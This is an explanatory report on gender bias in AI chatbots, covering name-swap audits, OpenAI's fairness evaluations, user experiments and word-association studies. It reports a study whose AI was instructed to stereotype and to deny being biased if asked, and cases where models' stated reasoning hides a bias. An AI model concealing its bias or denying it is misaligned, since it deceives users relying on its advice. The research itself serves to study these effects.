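The statistical test uses only the applications where the decision changed. Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs, and 60 applicants get an interview only as a woman while 30 get one only as a man, a gap of 3 percentage points. If gender made no difference, the 90 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. But after a Bonferroni correction for 50 features, this result would no longer be significant.

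The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found unmentioned gender bias in five models for hiring, five for loans and three for admissions. All of it favoured women, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, in line with most of the hiring audits. The hiring test used a single job description, for a software engineer, so it can't show whether the preference would hold for nurses or carpenters.

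A model's reasoning can look sound even when it hides a bias. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It never cited religion as a reason, but it treated the same debt level as decisive in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

To test their software, the researchers instructed a model to be biased in known ways, hiding some biases and stating others openly. The software found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. It can still miss features that nobody thinks to suggest, and rewriting an application to change one feature may change others too. Finding no unmentioned biases can also be misleading. The software found none in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, largely because the model mentioned applicants' demographics so often. The software counts even a denial that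 demographics mattered as a mention, as when Grok called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" in loan cases.

### What one user can find out

Emily can ask her salary question again as James, but she will learn very little from a single comparison. Suppose the chatbot's figures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. The table compares a chatbot that ignores names with one that suggests $5,820 more to James on average, the average gap in Born and colleagues' larger audit.

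| Times she asks under each name | Unbiased chatbot shows a gap of $5,820 or more, in either direction | Biased chatbot gives Emily the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 34% |
| 5 | 36% | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With one try under each name, an unbiased chatbot will usually look biased, and a biased one will appear to favour Emily about a third of the time. Even with 20 tries each, a gap of this size would be statistically significant less than half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result would require nearly 50 tries under each name, or about 600 for a gap of $1,594, the smallest in that audit.

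A user testing a chatbot for gender bias should first send the unchanged question several times to see how much the answers vary. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) did this when they tested AI feedback on school essays in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, resubmitting 300 unchanged essays to separate ordinary variation from the effect of gender. Three of the six models gave significantly different feedback when the prompt named the author as John at a boys' school or Emily at a girls' school. Swapping masculine words for feminine ones inside the essays changed the feedback from all six, an effect that a user who changed only the author's name would have missed. The reverse swap had no significant effect.

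Each try also needs a new chat with memory switched off, or the chatbot may still have Emily's real name or her earlier questions when she asks as James. Even with these precautions, the test covers only the name. Both messages are in her style and mention the same career break, so the comparison can't show whether those affect the answer. If she rewrites the message to sound like somebody else, she may change what it asks for, as GPT-4 did with the sailing instructor's letter.

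Asking the chatbot whether her gender affected the answer isn't a reliable test, since models' explanations often omit such influences. Repeating the question shows her how widely the figures vary. If ten tries give anything from $105,000 to $125,000, the $110,000 she saw first was only one of several answers she could have received, and she needs other evidence, such as advertised salaries, to choose among them.

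## OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT conversations

A single user would need dozens of new chats to learn whether her name changes one answer. OpenAI can make the same comparison on many real requests, and did so in its study of first-person fairness, published in 2024 and revised in 2025. Eloundou and colleagues call it the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chats. Earlier tests mostly used sentence templates or artificial questions, which show that a model has learned a stereotype but not how often users encounter it.

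### Replaying requests under different names

The researchers used 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else afterward. They had the chatbot answer each message again under two women's names and two men's names, drawn at random, which gave four comparisons per request between an answer to a woman's name and an answer to a man's.

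The researchers used GPT-4o to help sort the requests into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment, health and travel. These tasks covered only about 30% of requests, so they also set aside a random sample of 100,000 requests of any kind. They tested six OpenAI models: the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, and the smaller o1-mini and GPT-4o mini. Besides comparing women with men, they compared Asian, Black and Hispanic names with White ones.

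To protect privacy, software first removed personal information from the requests. GPT-4o then read the chats and gave the researchers only totals and short, generic descriptions. The examples in the paper and those shown to human raters come from two public collections of chats. These protections also prevent anyone outside OpenAI from reproducing the results. However, OpenAI published the hidden instructions that pass a user's profile to ChatGPT, so other researchers can run similar experiments on their own requests.

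### How a model judges the answers

For each comparison, GPT-4o receives the request and both answers, but not the name that produced each answer. It picks one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. It rates each pair twice, once with the answers in each order.

The researchers had to hide the names from GPT-4o because, when they told it which answer had gone to which group, it called almost any difference harmful. It often did the same after they swapped the group labels, even though the same difference can hardly be a stereotype in both directions.

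As with Ashley's and Anthony's project ideas, chance alone can produce stereotyped pairs, and reversed ones just as often. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs, as a share of all pairs

In GPT-4o mini's answers, reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones. At a net rate of 0.1%, that would mean about 11 stereotyped pairs and one reversed pair in 10,000. If names had no effect, the two numbers would be roughly equal, so names influence the answers, even though the judge labels few pairs as stereotyped or reversed.

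To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers asked a diverse group of people to rate 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes. They ran similar checks for race and for two features of style. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the average human rating, and how often the two agreed on the direction of the difference.

| What the judge compared | Correlation with people | Same direction |
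|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender results are therefore much more trustworthy than the others. Large models from other companies tracked the human ratings of gender stereotypes about as well as OpenAI's judge did (0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for the largest Llama 3.1), which eases the concern that a judge from OpenAI would go easy on OpenAI's chatbots. The smallest Llama 3.1 scored only 0.26, so a model that small is not a reliable judge.

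### Results by task, model and memory

On random requests, all six models had a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1%, or one pair in 1,000. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and highest for "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Career advice was also among the more biased tasks.

The overall rate is a poor guide to any one task, because most requests offer little opportunity for stereotyping. Even a low rate can also affect many people. If users sent 100 million requests and the chatbot knew the user's name in 15% of them, as ChatGPT did at the time, a net rate of 0.1% would affect about 15,000 answers.

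How ChatGPT learns the user's name also matters. It can take the name from memory or from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. For GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common with memory, although the same tasks tended to be the worst either way. One possible reason for the difference is the hidden message that accompanies custom instructions, which says that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. If so, a sentence of instructions about halves the rate of harmful stereotypes, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

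Harmful gender stereotypes were most common when comparing responses to White women's and White men's names, and least common when comparing responses to Asian women's and Asian men's names. The model may be less able to infer gender from some Asian names. Racial stereotypes were generally less common than gender stereotypes, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where the chatbot might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian name. The judge's ratings matched people's ratings less closely for race, so the lower rates for racial stereotypes are less certain.

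The researchers also compared four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, the last major stage of their post-training. Across 19 of the more biased tasks, the finished models' rates were about a fifth of the earlier ones. Rates fell most for GPT-4o mini, to 8% of the earlier rate, and least for GPT-4 Turbo, to 37%. Eloundou and colleagues note that other measures taken after the earlier training stage may account for part of the drop.

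GPT-4o also scored GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The scores showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race, so the results don't show that women got worse answers overall.

### Differences that no single pair reveals

Some differences are harmless in a single answer but recur across thousands. To find them, the researchers gave GPT-4o sets of seven requests with paired answers and asked it to list recurring differences. GPT-4o then merged duplicates and checked each remaining difference on a much larger set of chats. The researchers kept only the differences that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number tested.

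In random chats with GPT-4o mini, the answer to the woman used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half. Answers to men more often included extra context (51.4%) and specific examples (51.3%). Stories written for women more often used female pronouns for the main character (52.7%), and stories written for men more often had a slightly darker tone (51.8%).

These percentages are very close to 50, and people might not notice the differences. In one test, a user asked for the grammar mistake in "I are to finish this". GPT-4o rated one answer as certainly simpler in language, while people were slightly more likely to pick the other as simpler. The researchers therefore treat this part of the study as a proof of concept. If the pattern is real, though, the harm rate would miss it, because nobody would call a slightly simpler explanation a harmful stereotype.

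### The test in later system cards

In 2024, OpenAI announced that the method had become part of its standard evaluations and would inform decisions about releasing models. The company reports such evaluations in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both include a first-person fairness test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer test that is smaller and harder than the original, with over 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. A simulated user first gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and the model greets the user by that name. The user then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o is still the judge, as it was in the original study two years earlier.

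The card reports a score called harm_overall, which is the result on these prompts divided by ten. Suppose a model answers 600 prompts once with each kind of name, and the judge finds 15 stereotyped pairs and 3 reversed ones. The net rate is (15 − 3) ÷ 600, or 2%, so harm_overall is 0.2%. Each additional stereotyped pair would raise the score by about 0.017 percentage points.

OpenAI divides by ten because it chose the prompts to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic. That makes sense for GPT-4o mini, whose failures determined which prompts went into the test. It is less clear that the same factor applies to a model released two years later, and the card's description of the test contains no evidence that it does.

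Two models could both produce harmful stereotypes in 0.2% of ordinary requests but get different harm_overall scores. If the first fails on the same kinds of prompts as GPT-4o mini and scores 2% on the hard prompts, its harm_overall is 0.2%, which is correct. If the second fails on different kinds of prompts and scores only 0.5%, its harm_overall is 0.05%, a quarter of the true rate. To justify dividing by 10, OpenAI would also have to run each new model on a random sample of ordinary requests, as it did in 2024.

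Dividing every score by ten doesn't change which model does better, so harm_overall can still show whether a new model improves on an old one on these prompts. But it is a poor basis for comparison with the 2024 rates, because the requests differ and the name now appears in the conversation. The difference between memory and custom instructions suggests that where the name appears could change the result considerably on its own.

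The GPT-5.6 card presents the scores in a chart, and the text doesn't discuss whether the new models improved on earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, has no section on bias, though it covers topics such as health advice, factual errors and safety for teenagers. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but only OpenAI can replay its users' requests, so nobody else can supply results it doesn't publish.

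### Is the reported rate too low?

The researcher Vishal Mirza has objected that the reported rate seems low and that names are a narrow cue. OpenAI largely agrees on the second point, acknowledging that not every user gives ChatGPT their name and that other information probably affects the answers too. The test can't detect effects of a user's writing style or choice of topics, and it covers only English, two genders and names common in the United States.

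The rate could be too low if the judge misses many harmful pairs, and the check against human raters gives little evidence of how many it misses. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the full range of GPT-4o's ratings, from strongly stereotyped to strongly reversed. This sample is good for testing whether people agree with the judge on pairs it rates as stereotyped. But in ordinary chats, the judge finds no stereotype in the vast majority of pairs, and even a few misses per hundred of those would outnumber all the harmful pairs it catches.

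For example, if people would find a harmful stereotype in 1% of the pairs that GPT-4o considers harmless, and hardly ever a reversed one, the true rate would be roughly ten times the reported one. If GPT-4o considered 20 of the 50 pairs in the check harmless, there would be an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the check found no missed stereotypes. A check of this size therefore couldn't rule out that GPT-4o misses this many, though it doesn't show that it does. Having people rate several thousand random pairs from the public collections would give a much better estimate.

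The measurement can also produce false alarms, since people disagree about what counts as harmful. Subtracting the reversed pairs removes false alarms that are equally common in both directions, but not those that favour one direction. OpenAI says that defining a harmful stereotype needs more work.

### How a rate near 0.1% can coexist with a salary gap

A rate below 0.1% does not necessarily conflict with the audits in which models consistently advised women to ask for thousands of dollars less, because the two results measure different things. OpenAI's rate is the share of answer pairs that a judge considers harmful, across requests of every kind. Salary audits cover only salary questions and average the figures, so a small shift affects the result even if no single pair looks suspicious.

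In this invented example, users want to know what salary to ask for in 200 of every 100,000 requests, and the chatbot suggests $5,000 less to women on average. The suggested salaries for each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the chatbot has no other bias. The table shows the net rate for three judges, each of whom objects to a pair only when the two salaries differ by at least a certain amount.

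| Judge objects to a difference of | Man's figure higher | Woman's figure higher | Net rate, salary requests | Net rate, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 64% | 36% | 28% | 0.06% |
| $15,000 or more | 24% | 8% | 16% | 0.03% |
| $30,000 or more | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.006% |

The average gap is $5,000 in every row. Even the strictest judge, which flags any difference, gives an overall rate below 0.1%, because so few requests are about salaries. A more tolerant judge gives an even lower rate for the same chatbot. GPT-4o is instructed to ignore minor differences, so it is probably closer to the lower rows.

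The small share of salary requests can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also reported rates for individual tasks. Career advice stayed below 1% for every model except possibly GPT-3.5 Turbo, far less than the 3 to 28% in the table. But most people who want career advice probably don't ask for a salary figure. If one career request in 20 did, the 16% in the middle row would shrink to 0.8% for the whole task (16% ÷ 20), which is consistent with OpenAI's results.

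The models and prompts differ too. Born and colleagues tested newer models, gave pronouns along with the names, and asked for a number. OpenAI's researchers replayed whatever people had written, which may have included a current salary or job offer that reduced the name's influence. So the salary gap in ordinary ChatGPT use could be smaller than in the audits, but a low harm rate doesn't show that it is zero. OpenAI could measure the gap by selecting the requests that ask for a salary, replaying them under both sets of names and comparing the average figures, without having to judge harm.

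## Experiments on people who follow biased suggestions

To learn how biased suggestions affect people, researchers randomly give some participants a biased AI and others an unbiased one or none, then compare what the participants write, believe or choose. Audits don't measure these effects because they examine only the chatbot's answers. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers made the AI biased on purpose, and some of the largest experiments are about race or politics instead of gender.

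### Career plans for identical graduates

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 university students to write a career plan for an invented graduate. The study used four biographies, each mixing achievements, such as winning a hackathon, with teamwork or helping others. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns, and each student saw one version of one biography.

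Forty students wrote without AI. The others had to send at least three messages to Llama 3.3 70B, which had one of two system prompts. The biased prompt told it to suggest male-typical jobs for men and female-typical jobs for women, and to deny being biased if asked. The neutral prompt told it to consider only experience, skills and interests, and not to suggest stereotypical jobs.

Software labelled each sentence as agentic (about achievement, independence or pursuing a goal) or communal (about warmth or cooperation). The researchers also checked whether the recommended job matched the graduate's gender, counting a job as male- or female-typical if that sex makes up more than 60% of its workers in the United States. For comparison, Llama wrote 1,600 plans by itself.

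| Who wrote the plan | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Job matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, neutral prompt | 61.0% | 59.1% | 35.1% |
| Llama alone, biased prompt | 63.1% | 28.8% | 74.0% |
| Students without AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Students with neutral Llama | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
| Students with biased Llama | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

The bias passed into the students' plans. The gap in agentic sentences was 24 percentage points with the biased assistant and 12 without AI, and the whole increase came from the plans about women. Among students who wrote about a woman, 70% of those with the biased assistant recommended a female-typical job, compared with 15% of those with the neutral one. Each group had only about 20 students per version, so the exact sizes are uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gap runs from 15 to 33). But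 the difference between the two assistants is unlikely to be due to chance.

The students diluted the bias somewhat. Llama alone gave female-typical jobs to 93.5% of the women.

Llama's own matching scores were 0.740 under the biased prompt and 0.351 under the neutral one. The neutral score reflects a default of male-typical advice for everyone, not different treatment of women and men. Under that prompt, Llama recommended male-typical jobs to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, and female-typical jobs to hardly anyone. A male-typical job counts as a match for a man but not for a woman, so a model that treats the sexes identically can still score about a third.

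Students who used the neutral assistant matched jobs to gender less often (16 of 41) than students without AI (18 of 40). Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may therefore reduce stereotyping, but chance would easily produce a difference this small.

A more important gap in the design is that Llama always had instructions either to stereotype or to avoid stereotyping, so the experiment can't show what happens with the chatbot a student would normally open. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues, on peer reviews in German, in which neither the assistant nor the students' writing had measurable bias.

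It is also unclear how much the students' views changed. They were responsible for the final text, but they could have Llama draft the plan and then edit it. A student who came to picture the woman as a social worker could submit the same plan as one who pasted in a paragraph to finish the task. The difference hardly matters to anyone who later reads such a plan, or a reference letter written the same way.

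Wording that makes a woman sound more agentic, meaning assertive or goal-oriented, would not always help her either. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* describes a well-documented "backlash" effect, in which people penalise women who come across this way.

### First impressions of strangers

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) first measured people's own stereotyping, which makes it possible to see whether an AI adds to it. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young White men and women and picked the traits that fitted their first impression. Without AI, they tended to choose male-typical traits for men and female-typical traits for women. They then judged new faces while seeing recommendations they believed came from an AI. In the first two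 experiments, the recommendations were highlighted words that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the other two, they were short character descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written using such words.

Stereotyped recommendations increased participants' stereotyping in all four experiments. Recommendations that went against the stereotype led participants to choose more male-typical traits for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one of the two experiments that included them.

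Allan and colleagues conclude that recommendations are more persuasive when they agree with stereotypes. In the first experiment, the bias in people's choices was 37% as large as the bias in the AI's recommendations when these were fully stereotyped, but only 21% as large when they were fully counter-stereotyped. However, these percentages include the bias people started with. If that was 8% of the AI's bias, recommendations that shifted choices by an equal 29 points in either direction would produce the same two figures. Acceptance rates are better evidence for the conclusion. People accepted counter-stereotyped recommendations less often for men's faces, although whether a recommendation fitted the stereotype made no difference for women's faces.

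People who see only a face have little reason to reject a suggestion, but writers have ideas of their own. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé III studied people who wrote stories with predictive text. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, biased suggestions made the stories more stereotyped, but the stories still leaned towards stereotypes even when the suggestions went against stereotypes.

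### Opinions on public issues

The best evidence that biased suggestions can change people's beliefs, and not only what they write, comes from experiments on political topics. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two experiments with over 2,500 participants in *Science Advances* in 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. If a participant typed "In my view", the tool might continue with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional.

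Afterwards, participants rated their own position from 1 to 5. On average, those with the biased tool were almost half a point closer to its position than those without it. None of the issues that Science News lists was about gender, so the result shows that a biased tool can shift users' opinions, but not how strongly it would pass on gender stereotypes.

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, roughly 30% of users according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. These people selected themselves, so they aren't strictly comparable with the group that had no AI. But they probably disagreed with the tool more than the average user did, which would tend to hide a shift rather than create one. PsyPost also reports that autocomplete had a stronger effect than the same arguments presented as a list.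 This may be because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) found, people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on the ones it presents.

The result builds on an earlier experiment from the same group. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that argued for one side changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

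### Shortlists drawn up with a biased AI

Hiring audits that test only the model don't show whether an employer would overrule it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this for racial bias in *No Thoughts Just AI*. All the main candidates were men, because the researchers had earlier found larger racial than gender effects in AI screening.

The experiment had 528 American participants and 1,526 trials. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped trials in which a participant chose him. Each remaining shortlist therefore had either two White candidates and one other or one White candidate and two others. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

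| Simulated AI's recommendations | Shortlists with two White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White candidate, one other | 49% |
| Usually favour White candidates | 75% |
| Always favour White candidates | 90% |
| Usually favour the other group | 25% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% |

The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were White. With three places for four equally qualified candidates, each would have a 75% chance of being chosen if selection were unbiased. When the AI always favoured White candidates, the two White candidates took about 1.9 of the three places on average, a 95% chance each, and the other two took about 1.1, a 55% chance each. The drop from 75% to 55% is still serious for an applicant.

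The rows marked "usually" are more realistic than the extreme ones, because the researchers took that amount of bias from tests of three real models that match CVs to job descriptions. At that level, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. However, the experiment used equally good candidates, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. People would presumably overrule it more often if one candidate were clearly better. The participants were also online volunteers, and most had little or no hiring experience.

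Evidence from real recruiting is more favourable to human judgment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database themselves, AI matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and results were fairer when humans deliberated more. Wilson and colleagues' participants had about a minute per qualified CV, which may have encouraged them to rely on the AI. The two results are compatible because recruiters who search on their own have no recommendation to follow.

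### Warnings and awareness

Few people in these experiments noticed the bias. Roughly three-quarters of those who used Williams-Ceci and colleagues' assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". None of the 42 students with the biased Llama reported anything unusual, although the question was optional and some may have skipped it. They did know that the AI had affected their work, and on average rated its influence on the recommended career at 3.5 out of 5, about the same as students with the neutral assistant. But each student worked on only one graduate's plan, so they had nothing to compare the suggestions with.

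Naaman's team tested a general disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and Science News reports that participants remained just as open to influence, or nearly so. This is not too surprising, since such a notice doesn't indicate which way the suggestions are biased.

Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias in the hiring experiment. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, White-majority shortlists for high-status jobs were 45 percentage points less common when the AI always favoured the other racial group than when there was no AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when an extreme bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people resist a bias more easily if they recognise it. They cite an experiment by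 Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI once they noticed it was biased.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. They report in their abstract that this can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. None of the individual comparisons behind that number was statistically significant, so the result justifies a larger experiment but gives employers only weak evidence that bias training works.

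Deciding before seeing the AI's answer seems more promising. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about 33% of the time. The task did not involve gender, and no group in this comparison saw the AI's answer first. Naaman follows a similar rule, turning to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts.

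These experiments all took place within single sessions. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI's help kept making its errors without it, but the experiment covered only a matter of minutes. Over months of use, the effect could strengthen, or users could learn to discount a chatbot's suggestions.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results to ordinary chatbots is that the bias was artificially strong. In Llama's own plans under the biased prompt, the gender gap in agentic sentences had a Cohen's d of 1.9, compared with 0.14 to 0.56 for the salary gaps that Born and colleagues measured in models that had not been told to be biased. A weaker bias would presumably affect users less. But whoever deploys a chatbot can write its system prompt, and Naaman, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, called bias explicitly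 built into AI interactions "a very plausible scenario".

### The missing experiment on salary advice

No published study appears to have given people salary or career advice that differed by gender and then recorded what they did with it. Hossain and colleagues come closest, but their students planned someone else's career, and the plans had no real consequences.

Research on AI financial advice also does not show whether people follow the advice. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a working paper, *AI Financial Advice*, in which prompts written by men tended to produce more aggressive investment advice and higher simulated wealth than prompts written by women. About two-thirds of the gender gap in wealth came from differences in how men and women wrote their prompts. The other third arose because the model gave different advice on an identical prompt depending on whether the researchers attributed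 it to a woman or a man. The simulation estimates what would happen if people took the advice.

There is good evidence that advice can change negotiations when no AI is involved. Cullen and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments with over 3,100 job seekers in the American technology sector. A light-touch message of encouragement led more people to negotiate and raised their pay gains, while a large discount on negotiation coaching had no significant effect on how many tried. Women responded more strongly to both the message and the discount. The message did not give people a lower or higher target, so it is only indirect evidence about how they would respond to a chatbot's figure. If women also respond more to a chatbot, a low suggestion could cost them more than it would cost men.

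An experiment on salary advice would be feasible and needn't give anyone worse advice than they get now. Researchers could recruit women who are about to negotiate and randomly give half of them the chatbot's usual answer to a woman, and the other half its answer to a man with the same details. They would then record what each woman asked for and what she was paid. Suppose the advice differs by $5,820, the average gap in Born and colleagues' larger audit, and requests have a standard deviation of $20,000 among otherwise similar candidates. If the two groups' average requests differed by the full $5,820, about 185 women in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they differed by half that, the researchers would need about 740 in each group, still fewer in total than Cullen and colleagues recruited.

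## Studies that trace biased answers to training text

If a chatbot suggests a lower salary to Emily than to James, the training text is the obvious place to look for the reason, because a model begins pretraining with random internal numbers and no information about women, men or pay. To look for a link, researchers count patterns in text and check whether models reproduce them.

### From word counts to assumptions

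Suppose a small invented corpus mentions nurses and engineers near the words "she" and "he" this often:

| | Near "she" | Near "he" | Share near "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| engineer | 60 | 240 | 20% |

During pretraining, the model predicts the next word in sentences such as "The nurse said that...". If the next word is a pronoun, the best estimate from this corpus is an 80% chance of "she" after "nurse" (80 ÷ 100) and a 20% chance after "engineer" (60 ÷ 300). When a user later asks for a story about a nurse without mentioning gender, the model uses those probabilities to choose a pronoun.

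The raw counts would be misleading, because "she" appears near "engineer" almost as often as near "nurse". Researchers therefore compare each count with the count they would expect if the words were unrelated. If "she" makes up 40% of all pronouns in the corpus, but 80% of those near "nurse" and 20% of those near "engineer", it appears near "nurse" twice as often as expected and near "engineer" half as often. The logarithm of the ratio between the actual and expected counts is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). In base 2, it is +1 for "nurse" and −1 for "engineer".

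A language model doesn't store such a table, and it can also learn indirect links. If "Emily" often appears with "she", and "she" with childcare, the name can make advice about childcare more likely even if few sentences mention both "Emily" and childcare.

Counting nearby words is a crude way to measure gender bias in text. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, counts "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor. In the Pile, a large corpus that researchers used to train the Pythia models, about 66% of words occur near "he" and 44% near "she". *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) says that leftover Spanish text may inflate the figure for "he", which is also a Spanish verb form. Spanish text can't explain the whole pattern, though, because *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the corpus, lists "military" and "criminal" among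 the words associated more with "he", and "married" and "happy" among those associated more with "she".

### Early measurements of word associations

Before chatbots, researchers mostly studied word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program computes for a word from the words that appear around it. Words with similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity by the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is at most 1. In the embeddings that Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used, "scientist" scores 0.77 with "researcher", 0.20 with "smart" and 0.04 with "instead".

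In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used such scores to imitate the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. They took eight men's names, eight women's names, and short lists of words about careers and families. For each name, they subtracted its average similarity to the family words from its average similarity to the career words. The effect size, which can't exceed 2, is the difference between the men's and women's averages divided by the standard deviation across all the names.

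| Association | Embeddings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The two columns agree in direction, but their sizes aren't comparable because one reflects variation between words and the other reflects variation between people. The embeddings, which came from 840 billion words of web text, also predicted women's share of 50 occupations, with a correlation of 0.90. *Science* published a revised version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

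Eight names are a small sample. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes many studies of this kind for using short word lists and no neutral words for comparison, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, applied the method to separate embeddings for each decade of the 20th century. On average, the names of occupations were closer to words for men throughout the century, but the gap shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered those occupations.

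In modern news text, women's share of an occupation explained 46% of the variation in its gender association. Among occupations that people had also rated for how male or female they seem, these stereotype ratings explained 66% of the variation and women's actual share explained 41%. In a regression that included both, only the ratings remained significant. Chen and colleagues' story-writing models also matched ratings better than workforce data, and they may therefore have learned this pattern from text.

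In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey and colleagues compared words using embeddings from 630 billion words of web text. Words such as "person" and "humanity" were closer to words for men than to words for women (d = 0.47). Words for men were about equally close to traits that people consider typical of either sex, but words for women were closer to the traits considered typical of women (d = 0.34). This suggests that men are presented in web text as people in general and women as a special case. Benedetto and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italian degree advice, where a feminine word ending changed the recommendations but a masculine one barely did.

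But a male default in text doesn't always produce a male default in a model. GPT-3 did associate most occupations with men, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. More recent models write most of their fictional workers as women, although they presumably learned from much of the same web text.

### Age and gender, from web images to CVs

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, looked for a stereotype about the ages of women and men in images, text and ChatGPT. They chose age because it can be checked against official statistics. In the US census, they found no systematic age difference between working women and men.

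Women looked younger than men in every online source the researchers examined, which together contained nearly 1.4 million images and videos. The gap between the true ages of female and male celebrities was 6.5 years on IMDb, 5.4 in Google Images and 3.3 on Wikipedia. The pattern extended beyond celebrities, as women also looked younger in Google's images for 3,434 occupations and social roles. Women in sales were older than men in every census year the researchers checked, but looked younger in the images. The age gap tended to be larger in occupations with higher status and pay, though these correlations were only about 0.1.

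Text contained the same association between men and old age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles). Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

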